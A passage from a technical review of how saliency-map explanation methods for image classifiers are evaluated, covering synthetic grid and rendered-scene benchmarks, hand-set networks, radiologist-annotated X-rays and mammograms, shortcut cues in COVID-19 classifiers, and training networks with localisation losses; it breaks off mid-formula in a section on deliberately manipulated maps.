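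Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods showed the opposite pattern. On pixel-level maps in the grid pointing game, they put positive saliency outside the right tile almost as often as inside. Their nearly perfect results on DiFull are weak evidence of accuracy, because the gradient of a score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so these methods cannot mark one. A gradient map with completely wrong values inside the tile would also pass. RISE did poorly on both tests because its random masks reveal parts of several tiles at once, and it gives those parts equal credit.

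Some of the differences between methods came from the layer at which researchers usually apply them. Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, starting from coarse features that already correspond to whole objects, while Integrated Gradients normally explains the whole network from the pixels up. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last convolutional layer, the two methods did about equally well in the grid pointing game. Blurring also helped Integrated Gradients. On the VGG11 network, its pixel-level map did better than Grad-CAM after a blur 257 pixels wide. But each tile in these grids is only 224 pixels wide, so that much blur helps a method find the right quarter of the image but would make it useless for separating a wolf from the snow around it.

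Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested seven convolutional networks in an extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, and found the same trends. They also added LRP, and one version of it beat every other method in the grid pointing game at all layers. This result depended heavily on how much extra weight LRP was set to give positive contributions. With little extra weight, the maps located the tile poorly. They suggest that the successful version does well because it ignores negative contributions inside the network, so its maps leave out part of the computation. They also show that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and can highlight pixels that have no influence on the output.

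They left vision transformers to later work. *DAVE* (2026) proposes a saliency method for those networks and reports results for both the grid pointing game and the mass score for ImageNet boxes.

### Questions about rendered scenes

In the grid, the evidence is somewhere in a quarter of the image. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, narrowed it to a single object by asking the network questions. Their computer-rendered images show 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders placed at random on a plain grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The rendering program can mark that sphere's pixels as the reference region without an annotator.

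The dataset has 10,000 images and 39,761 of these simple questions, or about four per image. Changing the question about an image changes where the evidence is, so a method that ignores the network and outlines objects would draw the same map for every question and be right only by luck. The grey surface is the same in all images, so it gives no clue to the answer. Arras and colleagues evaluated maps with the mass score and the top-$n$ share instead of IoU.

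They trained one network on ordinary question-answering data and compared ten saliency methods on it. For each method they tried several variants and ten ways of combining the colour channels, and reported the best result. They also dropped the images for which Grad-CAM's map was empty. The results therefore show each method's best performance, which a user who doesn't know where the evidence is could not count on matching.

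The evidence is harder to locate for the other 100,000 questions, which involve counting, comparing or relations between objects. If the question is how many objects are left of the grey cube, the evidence could be the cube, the objects to its left, or both. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique answer and provide several reference regions for each of these questions, from the objects that the question singles out to every object used in any step of the reasoning.

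Even for the simple questions, the reference region may not contain all the evidence the network uses. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network may have to process the other objects and rule them out, so a faithful map could give them some saliency. An object's shadow on the grey surface can also indicate whether it is a cube or a sphere, but the reference region contains only the object. These effects are probably small for questions about colour and may be larger for questions about size or shape.

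### Networks with hand-set weights

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) objects to all tests that use designed images but a trained network. (This Zhang is not the one behind the original pointing game.) Many networks can reach the same accuracy on the same data while using different evidence, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A network that separates squares from circles may use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training images but used only the objects at the edge. A test that counted the central objects as evidence would have given a correct map a lower score for not highlighting them.

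Researchers still disagree about how serious this is. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, also argues that synthetic ground truth is trustworthy only with handcrafted models. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, accept trained networks. They placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on new images. They conclude that the networks used the shapes, so they count any saliency on the background as an error.

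Their design makes the scenery useless as a clue, but it doesn't establish which pixels of the shape matter. The empty shapes are a difficult case because an empty circle differs from a filled one only in its interior, where the background shows through. A network that uses those background pixels to tell the two apart is using relevant evidence, yet this would count as a mistake if the reference region covered only the drawn line.

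#### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the weights themselves. Each of their images has patches of several colours on a dark background, and the network has to name the patch colour with the most pixels. A few ordinary neurons can form a unit $I_N(x)$ that outputs 1 if $x = N$ and 0 for any other whole number. To detect a colour with red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$, the network computes

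$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

for every pixel. If all three values match, the result is $3 - 2 = 1$. If even one is wrong, it is 0. Later layers add up these ones for each colour and turn the totals into probabilities.

Every pixel of a given colour therefore has exactly the same effect on the total for that colour. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, pixels of the other patch colours lower it, and background pixels have no effect. This gives a correct value for each pixel, including its sign, which none of the other tests provides. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, so it is about the size of a small trained network.

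Zhang and colleagues scored maps using the $F_1$ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is much like the mass score, and recall measures how fully the map covers the relevant pixels. A method passed if its $F_1$ score was at least 0.5.

Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual baseline, a plain black image, but passed when Zhang and colleagues used the images' true background, an almost black grey (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). LIME failed with one program for dividing the image into patches and passed with another. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for deep networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong, marking evidence against a colour as evidence for it. Grad-CAM passed as a way of finding positive evidence after the reference region was smoothed to allow for its coarse maps.

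Zhang and colleagues used the same network to check the deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues had offered as a replacement for human annotation. They ranked the saliency methods by each test and by how well they matched the known evidence, then computed the correlation between the rankings. It was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then added connections that made the network react unpredictably to colours outside its designed set, as a trained network may react to unfamiliar images. The correlation fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Insertion was almost useless for identifying the right method once the altered images contained colours that the network hadn't been built for.

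### What each design guarantees

The tests differ in how the researchers fix the evidence and in what they still have to assume.

| Test | How the researchers fix the evidence | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and squares | By the labels | Which objects change the network's answer | Which part of an object it uses |
| Grid pointing game | By the choice of photographs | Each tile is enough for its own label | Whether other tiles add to the score |
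| Disconnected tiles | By the network's connections | The other tiles have no effect | Which pixels in the tile matter |
| CLEVR-XAI | By the question | The answer is a property of one object | Whether the network also uses other objects or shadows |
| AttributionLab | By the network's weights | What every pixel contributes | Whether trained networks behave similarly |

Only the disconnected tiles and AttributionLab give a guarantee that doesn't depend on what a network learned, but both require a network that nobody would use in practice. The grid pointing game leaves the network unchanged and has the weakest guarantee of the five.

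### Whether the results carry over to photographs

Kim and colleagues call their results roughly "an optimistic upper bound" on what a saliency method can do in more complicated settings, in reply to the objection that a method that fails on white squares might still work on wolves. They tested this by replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums while the networks followed the same rules, and the scores fell. Every method's mass score was now far below 0.5 in its worst group of images, even under the simple rules.

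That supports their reply, but the bound isn't strict, because a toy image can suit some methods better than others. *AttributionLab* gives a reason to suspect this for Integrated Gradients, which assigns exactly zero to any pixel that already equals the baseline. If Kim and colleagues used the usual black baseline, it matched their black background, so the method could put saliency only on the objects. This may partly explain why it was among the best methods in their study. A photograph of a wolf in snow has no such background, and nobody knows the right baseline for it.

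Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and that passing their test doesn't prove a method faithful. They present the test as a way to catch failures, arguing that a method that is unfaithful under controlled conditions can't be relied on elsewhere. This argument is fair against a method meant to work for any network, but weaker against one meant only for trained networks. The colour detector switches off completely if a pixel's red value changes by 1, while a trained network probably responds more gradually, which would make it easier to explain with a gradient method. Zhang and colleagues also ran the methods on photographs with the trained network VGG16. The maps again changed with the baseline and with the way LIME divided the image, but the researchers couldn't check which maps were right.

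The objection has less force against Rao and colleagues, whose networks keep their trained weights and process real photographs. They admit that cutting the connections is artificial, so they added the milder DiPart, which gave very similar results. They describe DiFull as a coarse check that any faithful method should pass. Grad-CAM's failure is also easy to trace to how it computes its weights, so we have good reason to expect the same error in an ordinary photograph whenever a feature affects the score in one place and not in another.

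None of these tests measures whether a method can separate an animal from its surroundings. In the grid, the wolf and its snow share a tile, so a map gets full marks for highlighting either, whichever one the network used. In the rendered scenes, the surroundings are uninformative by design. A method could pass all five tests and still highlight the wolf when the classifier had used the snow.

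## Medical images marked by radiologists

Scoring heatmaps against human-drawn boxes looks most convincing in medicine. A radiologist's box on a chest X-ray marks the disease, and a classifier that relies on anything else may misdiagnose the next patient. A heatmap that misses the disease also seems useless to a doctor who wants to check the diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the hope that heatmaps would let physicians see whether a model relies on the areas they would examine themselves or on irrelevant ones.

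Researchers treat boxes drawn by radiologists as the evidence they need to draw a finding from a heatmap. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes a tuberculosis classifier and examines a few of its heatmaps, but calls this step "primarily exploratory" because there were no boxes to compare them with. Medical training helps radiologists mark disease more accurately than untrained people can, but it adds no information about the classifier.

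### Ten findings on chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on chest X-rays of 500 patients in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (preprint 2021, journal publication 2022). The findings included an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions, and "support devices" such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which showed how well a second group of experts would do on the same test.

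The study covered seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the second group of radiologists, using IoU and the pointing game, which they call the hit rate. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0 per cent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4 per cent lower.

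Lung lesions had the largest gap, 76.2 per cent for IoU and 65.9 per cent for the hit rate. Grad-CAM generally did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Its map had only 14 by 14 cells, so when the researchers stretched it over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels on a side. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images*, which compared Grad-CAM maps with a radiologist's boxes by eye, also found that Grad-CAM located small lung nodules poorly in two of its three experiments.

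The result for support devices is harder to explain. The network detected them very well, with an area under the curve of 0.969 (the chance that it scores an X-ray with a device above one without), but its saliency maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355. Tubes are thin, and a coarse grid can't trace them. The annotation rules may also be responsible, because the radiologists had instructions to leave out heart monitor wires and skin stickers. A patient with monitor wires is probably more likely to have a tube as well. If the network used the wires as evidence, a faithful map would highlight them and count as a miss.

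Saporta and colleagues also found that overlap was better when the network was more confident, and suggested that heatmaps could be safer to use in those cases. The correlation was weak (0.285 across all findings). Part of it may come from the procedure, which replaced the map with an empty one whenever the predicted probability fell below a cut-off, so those predictions had an IoU of zero whatever their original maps had shown.

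### How far radiologists agree with each other

A map can't reasonably be expected to match one radiologist better than another radiologist does. Of the ten findings, the two groups of radiologists agreed best on enlarged hearts, with an average IoU of 0.720. For two outlines of the same size, that means about 84 per cent of each lies within the other. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists use clinical discretion to decide where a finding ends, and that hospitals and countries teach this differently. The two groups agreed better on single points than on outlines. For four findings, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), more than 90 per cent of the second group's points fell inside the first group's outline.

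Expert agreement is therefore a practical limit on the score, though maps can exceed it. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the second group for two findings, and its IoU was more than double theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

A blob that extends onto healthy tissue can have a higher IoU than a radiologist's marks that are all on the disease. Suppose the reference outline covers 40 cells, and a second radiologist marks only the 10 densest cells inside it. The second radiologist's IoU is 10/40, or 0.25. A blob of 80 cells that includes the whole outline has an IoU of 40/80, or 0.50, although half of it lies on healthy tissue.

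*Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports an average IoU of 0.82 between CAM maps and experts' markings, higher than the best agreement between radiologists in the larger study by Saporta and colleagues. But the paper used only 20 X-rays, and a coarse map can match an expert's marking closely if the expert marks most of a lung. Saporta and colleagues also left pneumonia out of their ten findings because it is a clinical diagnosis, which doctors don't make from the X-ray alone. A box labelled "pneumonia" therefore marks a cloudy area that someone has interpreted as pneumonia.

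### A map that uses neither the patient nor the classifier

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues measured how well a map could score without any information about the patient. They averaged all the radiologists' annotations from the training and validation X-rays into one fixed map and scored it on new patients. They compared its score with those of eight saliency methods on an InceptionV3 network and those of networks trained on the annotations to locate the disease.

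They scored maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over every possible threshold and equals 1 for a perfect map. *AttributionLab*'s $F_1$ score combines the same two measures.

| Map | Pneumothorax, outlines | Pneumonia, boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
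| Average of earlier annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which uses Integrated Gradients to build its map from whole regions, was significantly better than the average map on both diseases. The average map does well because chest X-rays all show the same part of the body in much the same position, so disease tends to appear in similar places. The average map is a baseline for how well a method can score without responding to the classifier, as the centre of the image is for photographs.

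XRAI also failed the random-weights check on both datasets. After Arun and colleagues randomised the whole network, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than two different patients' maps usually resemble each other. Grad-CAM passed the check on both datasets but did not beat the average map on either. Choosing a saliency method by its agreement with radiologists would therefore favour XRAI, although Grad-CAM's maps depended more clearly on what the network had learned. XRAI's maps did depend partly on the network, since they located both diseases better with trained weights than with random ones.

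Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate disease when doctors want to know its location. The last row of the table supports this advice. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied four criteria of this kind to X-rays of the arm and reached the conclusion in its title.

### Breast cancer on mammograms

In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, 2024), three breast radiologists together drew boxes around confirmed cancers in the scans of 1,496 women, using pathology reports as a guide. The study also included 1,496 women without cancer, whose scans had no boxes. It had no second group of radiologists and no average map for comparison. The researchers trained a ResNet50 network on the scans of three quarters of the women and tested it on the rest.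 It detected 69 per cent of the cancers, and 88 per cent of its positive results were correct.

In the pointing game, with a 15-pixel margin around each box, Grad-CAM scored 0.41, Eigen-CAM 0.35 and Grad-CAM++ 0.30. The differences were not statistically significant. The scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only cancers that the network had detected (0.41, 0.36 and 0.31). Cerekci and colleagues conclude that the methods often do not adequately show how the network reaches its decisions.

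That conclusion assumes that the network used the tumour whenever it classified an image correctly, which the study did not test. The radiologists also drew the boxes by consensus, so the study has no measure of how often another expert would have pointed inside them.

The network's design may explain some of the misses. It received two views of the same breast, one from above and one at an angle, as two channels of a single input. Grad-CAM normally produces one map for the whole input, so both views would share the same peak. A tumour rarely has the same coordinates in both views, yet the researchers scored each view separately. A peak on the tumour in one view could therefore miss it in the other, even if the network had used the tumour in both.

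### Hospital markers and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. To test such classifiers, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They used 408 positive X-rays collected from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so any visible difference between the two sources predicted the disease.

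The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses many real images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. They then trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but often also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders.

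Neither technique proves that the classifier depended on the markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each. According to the reported p-values, no random swap lowered the positive X-ray's log odds by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57.

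These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show how strongly a marker can affect the output but not how often it determines the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues did not report a similar edit for the diaphragm or the heart. They argue that these areas probably reflect differences in patient positioning, partly because radiologists don't routinely use them to assess COVID-19. This argument rests on plausibility, and a network could in principle have found a real sign of the disease there.

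In a study designed like the mammogram one, a map that correctly highlighted a side marker would have counted as a failure of the saliency method.

### What a miss can mean

The saliency map for a pneumothorax may peak outside the radiologist's outline for several reasons. The saliency method may have highlighted something the classifier didn't use. If the map is accurate, the classifier may rely on a hospital's marker or on the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. Arun and colleagues point out that much of this tube can lie outside the marked area. The classifier may also have used a real effect of the disease, since a large pneumothorax can push the heart towards the other side of the chest.

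Comparing several saliency methods doesn't establish what a network relies on. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* shows maps from many variants of LRP and a related method for one network and one X-ray. Some concentrate on the cloudy area and others highlight normal anatomy. They are unlikely to all be right about the network, but choosing the ones that match the visible disease assumes that the network relies on the disease.

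Two tests can separate the explanations. The first, used by DeGrave and colleagues, replaces the highlighted area with the same area from another patient's X-ray and compares the change in the score with the effect of random swaps. If the change is large by comparison, the classifier uses something in that area. The second test checks whether that cue still distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones when all of them are untreated and were X-rayed at the same hospital in the same way.

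| Reason for the miss | Effect of replacing the highlighted area | Does the cue still indicate disease in the second test? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor map | No larger than for random areas | Not applicable |
| Hospital marker or drainage tube | Much larger | No |
| Real sign outside the outline | Much larger | Yes |

The change in the first test can also be small when the classifier has a second cue that is sufficient by itself. Replacing several highlighted areas together would help detect this. Replacing the marked disease with healthy tissue would also show whether the classifier used the disease at all.

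Testing at a new hospital cannot fully replace the second test, because drainage tubes are common everywhere. A classifier that relies on them could do well at any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues make a similar point about a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, both of which networks could recognise at hospitals they had not been trained on.

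### Claims based on high scores

A saliency map can also agree with radiologists when the classifier is faulty. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that LRP maps for their COVID-19 classifier highlighted areas that radiologists considered important, but they still found bias in the data. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways that experts found hard to spot. The changes reduced a commercial prototype's area under the curve by 8.6 per cent but left its saliency map the same. If that map had been inside a radiologist's box before the change, its score would have stayed the same even though the diagnoses got worse.

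Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, make a strong claim from box scores. They trained networks to detect seven findings on chest X-rays, with a penalty when Grad-CAM highlighted areas outside the radiologists' boxes. They then scored the maps against boxes in three ways:

- the share of the brightest half of the map's pixels that lies in the boxes
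- the mass score
- the share of boxes in which at least 1 per cent of the pixels belong to that brightest half.

The researchers report better "spatial faithfulness" with little loss of accuracy. However, their three scores measure plausibility, and the first, the mass score, is the same quantity that the penalty rewards during training. The third is so lenient that ordinary networks did relatively well on it with maps that spread over much of the X-ray. When the researchers increased the penalty, the mass score rose but the other two fell.

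Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that the boxes are coarse and may include healthy tissue or leave out part of the disease. They say they want to stop networks from relying on misleading cues, but they measure only accuracy and agreement with the boxes. Akter and colleagues are more cautious in their brain tumour study, claiming only better localisation. Tests on X-rays with swapped side markers, before and after the new training, would show directly whether the networks had come to depend less on the markers.

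## Training classifiers to look inside the box

The penalty that Faruqui and Dubey used for chest X-rays is an example of model guidance, in which developers train a classifier both to give the right label and to produce saliency maps that fall inside annotators' boxes. Researchers who grade saliency methods assume that a box around the wolf shows what the classifier used, and they may be wrong. In model guidance, the box shows what the developers want the classifier to use, which is their decision. But a higher localisation score after training doesn't prove that the classifier now relies on the wolf.

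### Adding a loss for the map

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several forms of guidance. They took networks trained on ImageNet and retrained them on VOC 2007 and COCO, where a photograph can have several labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gets the labels wrong.
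2. For each photograph, pick one correct label at random and compute the saliency map for it.
3. Compare the map with all the boxes for that label to get a localisation loss.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the map counts.

They tested four localisation losses. The Energy loss, their own proposal, is the negative of the mass score. The other three first divide the map by its highest value. The $L_1$ loss averages the absolute difference between the map and a mask that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) penalises only low saliency inside the box. RRR\*, named after Ross and colleagues' *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), adds up the squared saliency outside the box only.

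The earlier 10 by 10 wolf map shows how the losses differ. Lower is better.

| Map | Energy | $L_1$ | PPCE | RRR\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map, with some saliency on the snow | −0.60 | 0.27 | Infinite | 1.11 |
| Only the ten brightest wolf cells | −1.00 | 0.20 | Infinite | 0 |
| The whole box, evenly | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole picture, evenly | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 70 |

PPCE cannot discourage the use of snow, because a map that covers the whole picture gets the best possible value. The $L_1$ loss favours maps that fill the box, including the snow between the wolf's legs. The Energy loss is equally low for a map of the wolf's face and a map of the whole box, so the network can use whichever part of the animal is informative.

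In Rao and colleagues' tests, the Energy loss gave the best combination of mass score and classification accuracy, and $L_1$ usually gave the best combination of IoU and accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the Energy loss trains the network directly on the mass score, and IoU is higher when saliency fills the box. Rao and colleagues also ran a more informative test, using the object outlines available for some VOC photographs. Within the boxes, networks trained with the Energy loss put more of their saliency on the object than those trained with $L_1$. *Attri-Net* later adopted the Energy loss for its chest X-ray classifier, with pixel-level annotations instead of boxes.

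Guidance works with boxes for only a small share of the training photographs. With boxes for 25 of the VOC training photographs (1 per cent), the mass score rose by up to 23.0 points, while the $F_1$ score for classification fell by 0.3. Boxes for 10 per cent of the photographs worked about as well as boxes for all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50 per cent during training made almost no difference to results with the Energy loss, but clearly worsened results with the $L_1$ loss, which trains the network to fill the enlarged box.

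A few networks improved in both localisation and accuracy, one of them by 7.2 points in mass score and 1.4 in $F_1$. In general, though, better localisation came with lower accuracy. Rao and colleagues explain that guidance discourages the network from using context, which still helps in testing because the test photographs have the same surroundings as the training photographs. Ordinary test photographs therefore can't show whether the lost accuracy had depended on a shortcut or on a sound clue.

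### Birds on the wrong background

To test whether guidance changes what a network relies on, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a version of the pasted-bird dataset in which every waterbird in the training pictures has a water background and every landbird has a land background. The test pictures are balanced, as in the original dataset. The researchers trained some networks to name the bird, with the inside of the box as the target region, and others to name the background, with the outside of the box as the target. For both tasks, they used boxes for only 1 per cent of the training pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs.

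| Training | Bird task: waterbirds on land | Bird task: all pictures | Background task: waterbirds on land | Background task: all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Energy | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| $L_1$ | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

In the training pictures, "waterbird" and "water" label exactly the same images, so the bird and background tasks are identical without guidance. The two unguided figures for waterbirds on land therefore add up to 100, with the network classifying by the bird 43.4 per cent of the time and by the background 56.6 per cent. Boxes for 1 per cent of the pictures were enough to shift the network towards either the bird or the background. The 12.7-point gain from the Energy loss on the bird task is well outside the variation between runs, but the 2.2-point gain from $L_1$ on the background task is not.

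The accuracy figures are evidence that the network relies less on the background, which the maps alone could not show. The localisation loss rewards the map directly, so a better map after training shows only that training reduced that loss. The training set contains no waterbirds on land, so a network that still decided by the background would mislabel them however good its maps looked. But the change was limited. The guided network still mislabelled 44 per cent of these birds, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

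### A flat gradient is not independence

A network can still rely on the surroundings when training penalises saliency outside the box. Suppose its score for "wolf" depends only on the brightness of the ground, measured from 0 to 1. The score is 0 below a brightness of 0.4 and 1 above 0.6. If the ground in every training photograph is either dark grass at 0.2 or snow at 0.9, a small change in brightness does not change the score for any of them. The gradient on the ground is therefore zero, and so is the penalty, although the ground alone determines the label.

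Heo, Piratla and colleagues (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, 2023) analysed this problem mathematically for a simpler kind of model and demonstrated it with a small network. They conclude that a gradient penalty removes reliance on surroundings only if the whole network responds very smoothly to its input. Developers can make it smooth by keeping its weights small, but this also weakens its response to the object. On ImageNet photographs with masks over misleading regions, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4 to 88.3 per cent.

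Their alternative trains on predictions instead of maps. It searches for the change to the masked pixels that most damages the prediction, then trains the network to give the right label despite that change. They tested this on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where ordinarily trained networks had learned to use the nutrient solution behind the leaf. When they replaced the background with a uniform colour, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8 per cent for ordinary training, 68.2 for the gradient penalty and 78.5 for the new method. This test somewhat favours the new method, because its training also alters the background.

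In the examples Heo and colleagues print, the maps of the network trained with the gradient penalty lie entirely on the leaf, so they would do very well in the pointing game. But the maps cover only a small part of the leaf, and the researchers suspect that the smoothing deprived the network of useful evidence from the rest of the leaf.

The gradient penalty had a more serious drawback in a test on skin photographs, where networks trained with it missed more cancers. About half of the harmless lesions in the dataset had a coloured patch next to them, and ordinary networks learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. With the penalty, accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6 to 63.2 per cent, a drop that a localisation score would not reveal.

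Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the gradient penalty but applied it to the largest gradient they could find while varying the masked pixels. In the wolf example, a wide enough search would reach a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, where the gradient is large. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so they tried three approximations, and which one worked best depended on the data. On the skin photographs, random sampling raised accuracy on the worst group to 78.2 per cent, from 51.7 per cent with ordinary training. On the leaves, random sampling reached only 66.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. A method that computes an upper limit on the gradient reached 82.3 per cent there.

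### When the map and the accuracy disagree

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with better saliency maps also make better predictions, using chest X-rays with boxes around signs of pneumonia. X-rays can pass through the body from front to back or from back to front, and the two views look different. In the training set, 90 per cent of the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from one direction, and in the test set 90 per cent were X-rayed from the other, so a network that relied on the view would do worse than guessing. They also built a version of the data in which the view was unrelated to the diagnosis.

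They compared five ways of using the boxes, two of which appear in the table below. GradMask penalises gradients outside the boxes. ActDiff (activation difference) scrambles the pixels outside the boxes and penalises differences between the network's internal features for the scrambled and original X-rays. The table gives the area under the curve (guessing scores 0.5) and the IoU between gradient maps and boxes.

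| Training | Area under the curve, view reversed | IoU, view reversed | Area under the curve, view uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

A developer who chose by IoU would pick GradMask, whose predictions were no better than guessing when the view was reversed. ActDiff made much better predictions, although its maps overlapped the boxes slightly less than the ordinary network's did. On artificial images where the misleading cue was a small square in a corner, overlap and accuracy improved together.

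The view of an X-ray changes the whole image, including the part inside the box, so a box cannot exclude it. Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor predictions may not always be caused by a particular part of the image. They also caution that they used small samples and large, deliberate differences between the training and test sets. Their IoU also depends on the saliency methods, so an unfaithful method could account for some of the disagreement.

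#### Brain scans without tumour masks

Akter and colleagues' brain tumour study is a milder case. The dataset has 3,064 magnetic resonance images, each a slice through the head, from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. The added loss, called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, doesn't use the radiologists' tumour masks. Instead, the training method flips or crops a scan, computes a new Grad-CAM map and compares it with the original map, flipped or cropped the same way. The loss is low when the two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other scans. It could therefore be low even for a network that always highlighted the same misleading cue.

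The added loss raised classification accuracy from 93.63 per cent with ordinary training to 94.87 per cent. It also raised pointing accuracy by about 9 points and the mass score by about 7, but the insertion, deletion and region-removal tests gave conflicting results. The results conflicted within tumour types too. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92, but region removal got slightly worse, from 0.42 to 0.39.

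Akter and colleagues cite earlier work by Wallis and Buvat showing that a classifier can predict the type of tumour in this dataset from information outside the tumour, including anatomy and the choice of slice. This makes better localisation harder to interpret. The results for pituitary tumours are consistent with a reliance on such information. Both networks identified more than 94 per cent of them, yet the map's highest point lay on the tumour in only 7.13 per cent of cases before the new training and 12.67 per cent after. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could also explain some of these misses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing both networks on scans with the tumour covered.

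Akter and colleagues list other limitations besides the single random seed. They used one dataset, one type of network and one saliency method, and some of the random crops may have removed relevant anatomy. They also did not measure how consistent the maps became, although the new loss trained only for consistency.

### Maps that move while the predictions stay

A developer can deliberately train a network to produce misleading maps, using the same kind of loss as model guidance. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet networks with

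$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h - m \rVert^2,$$

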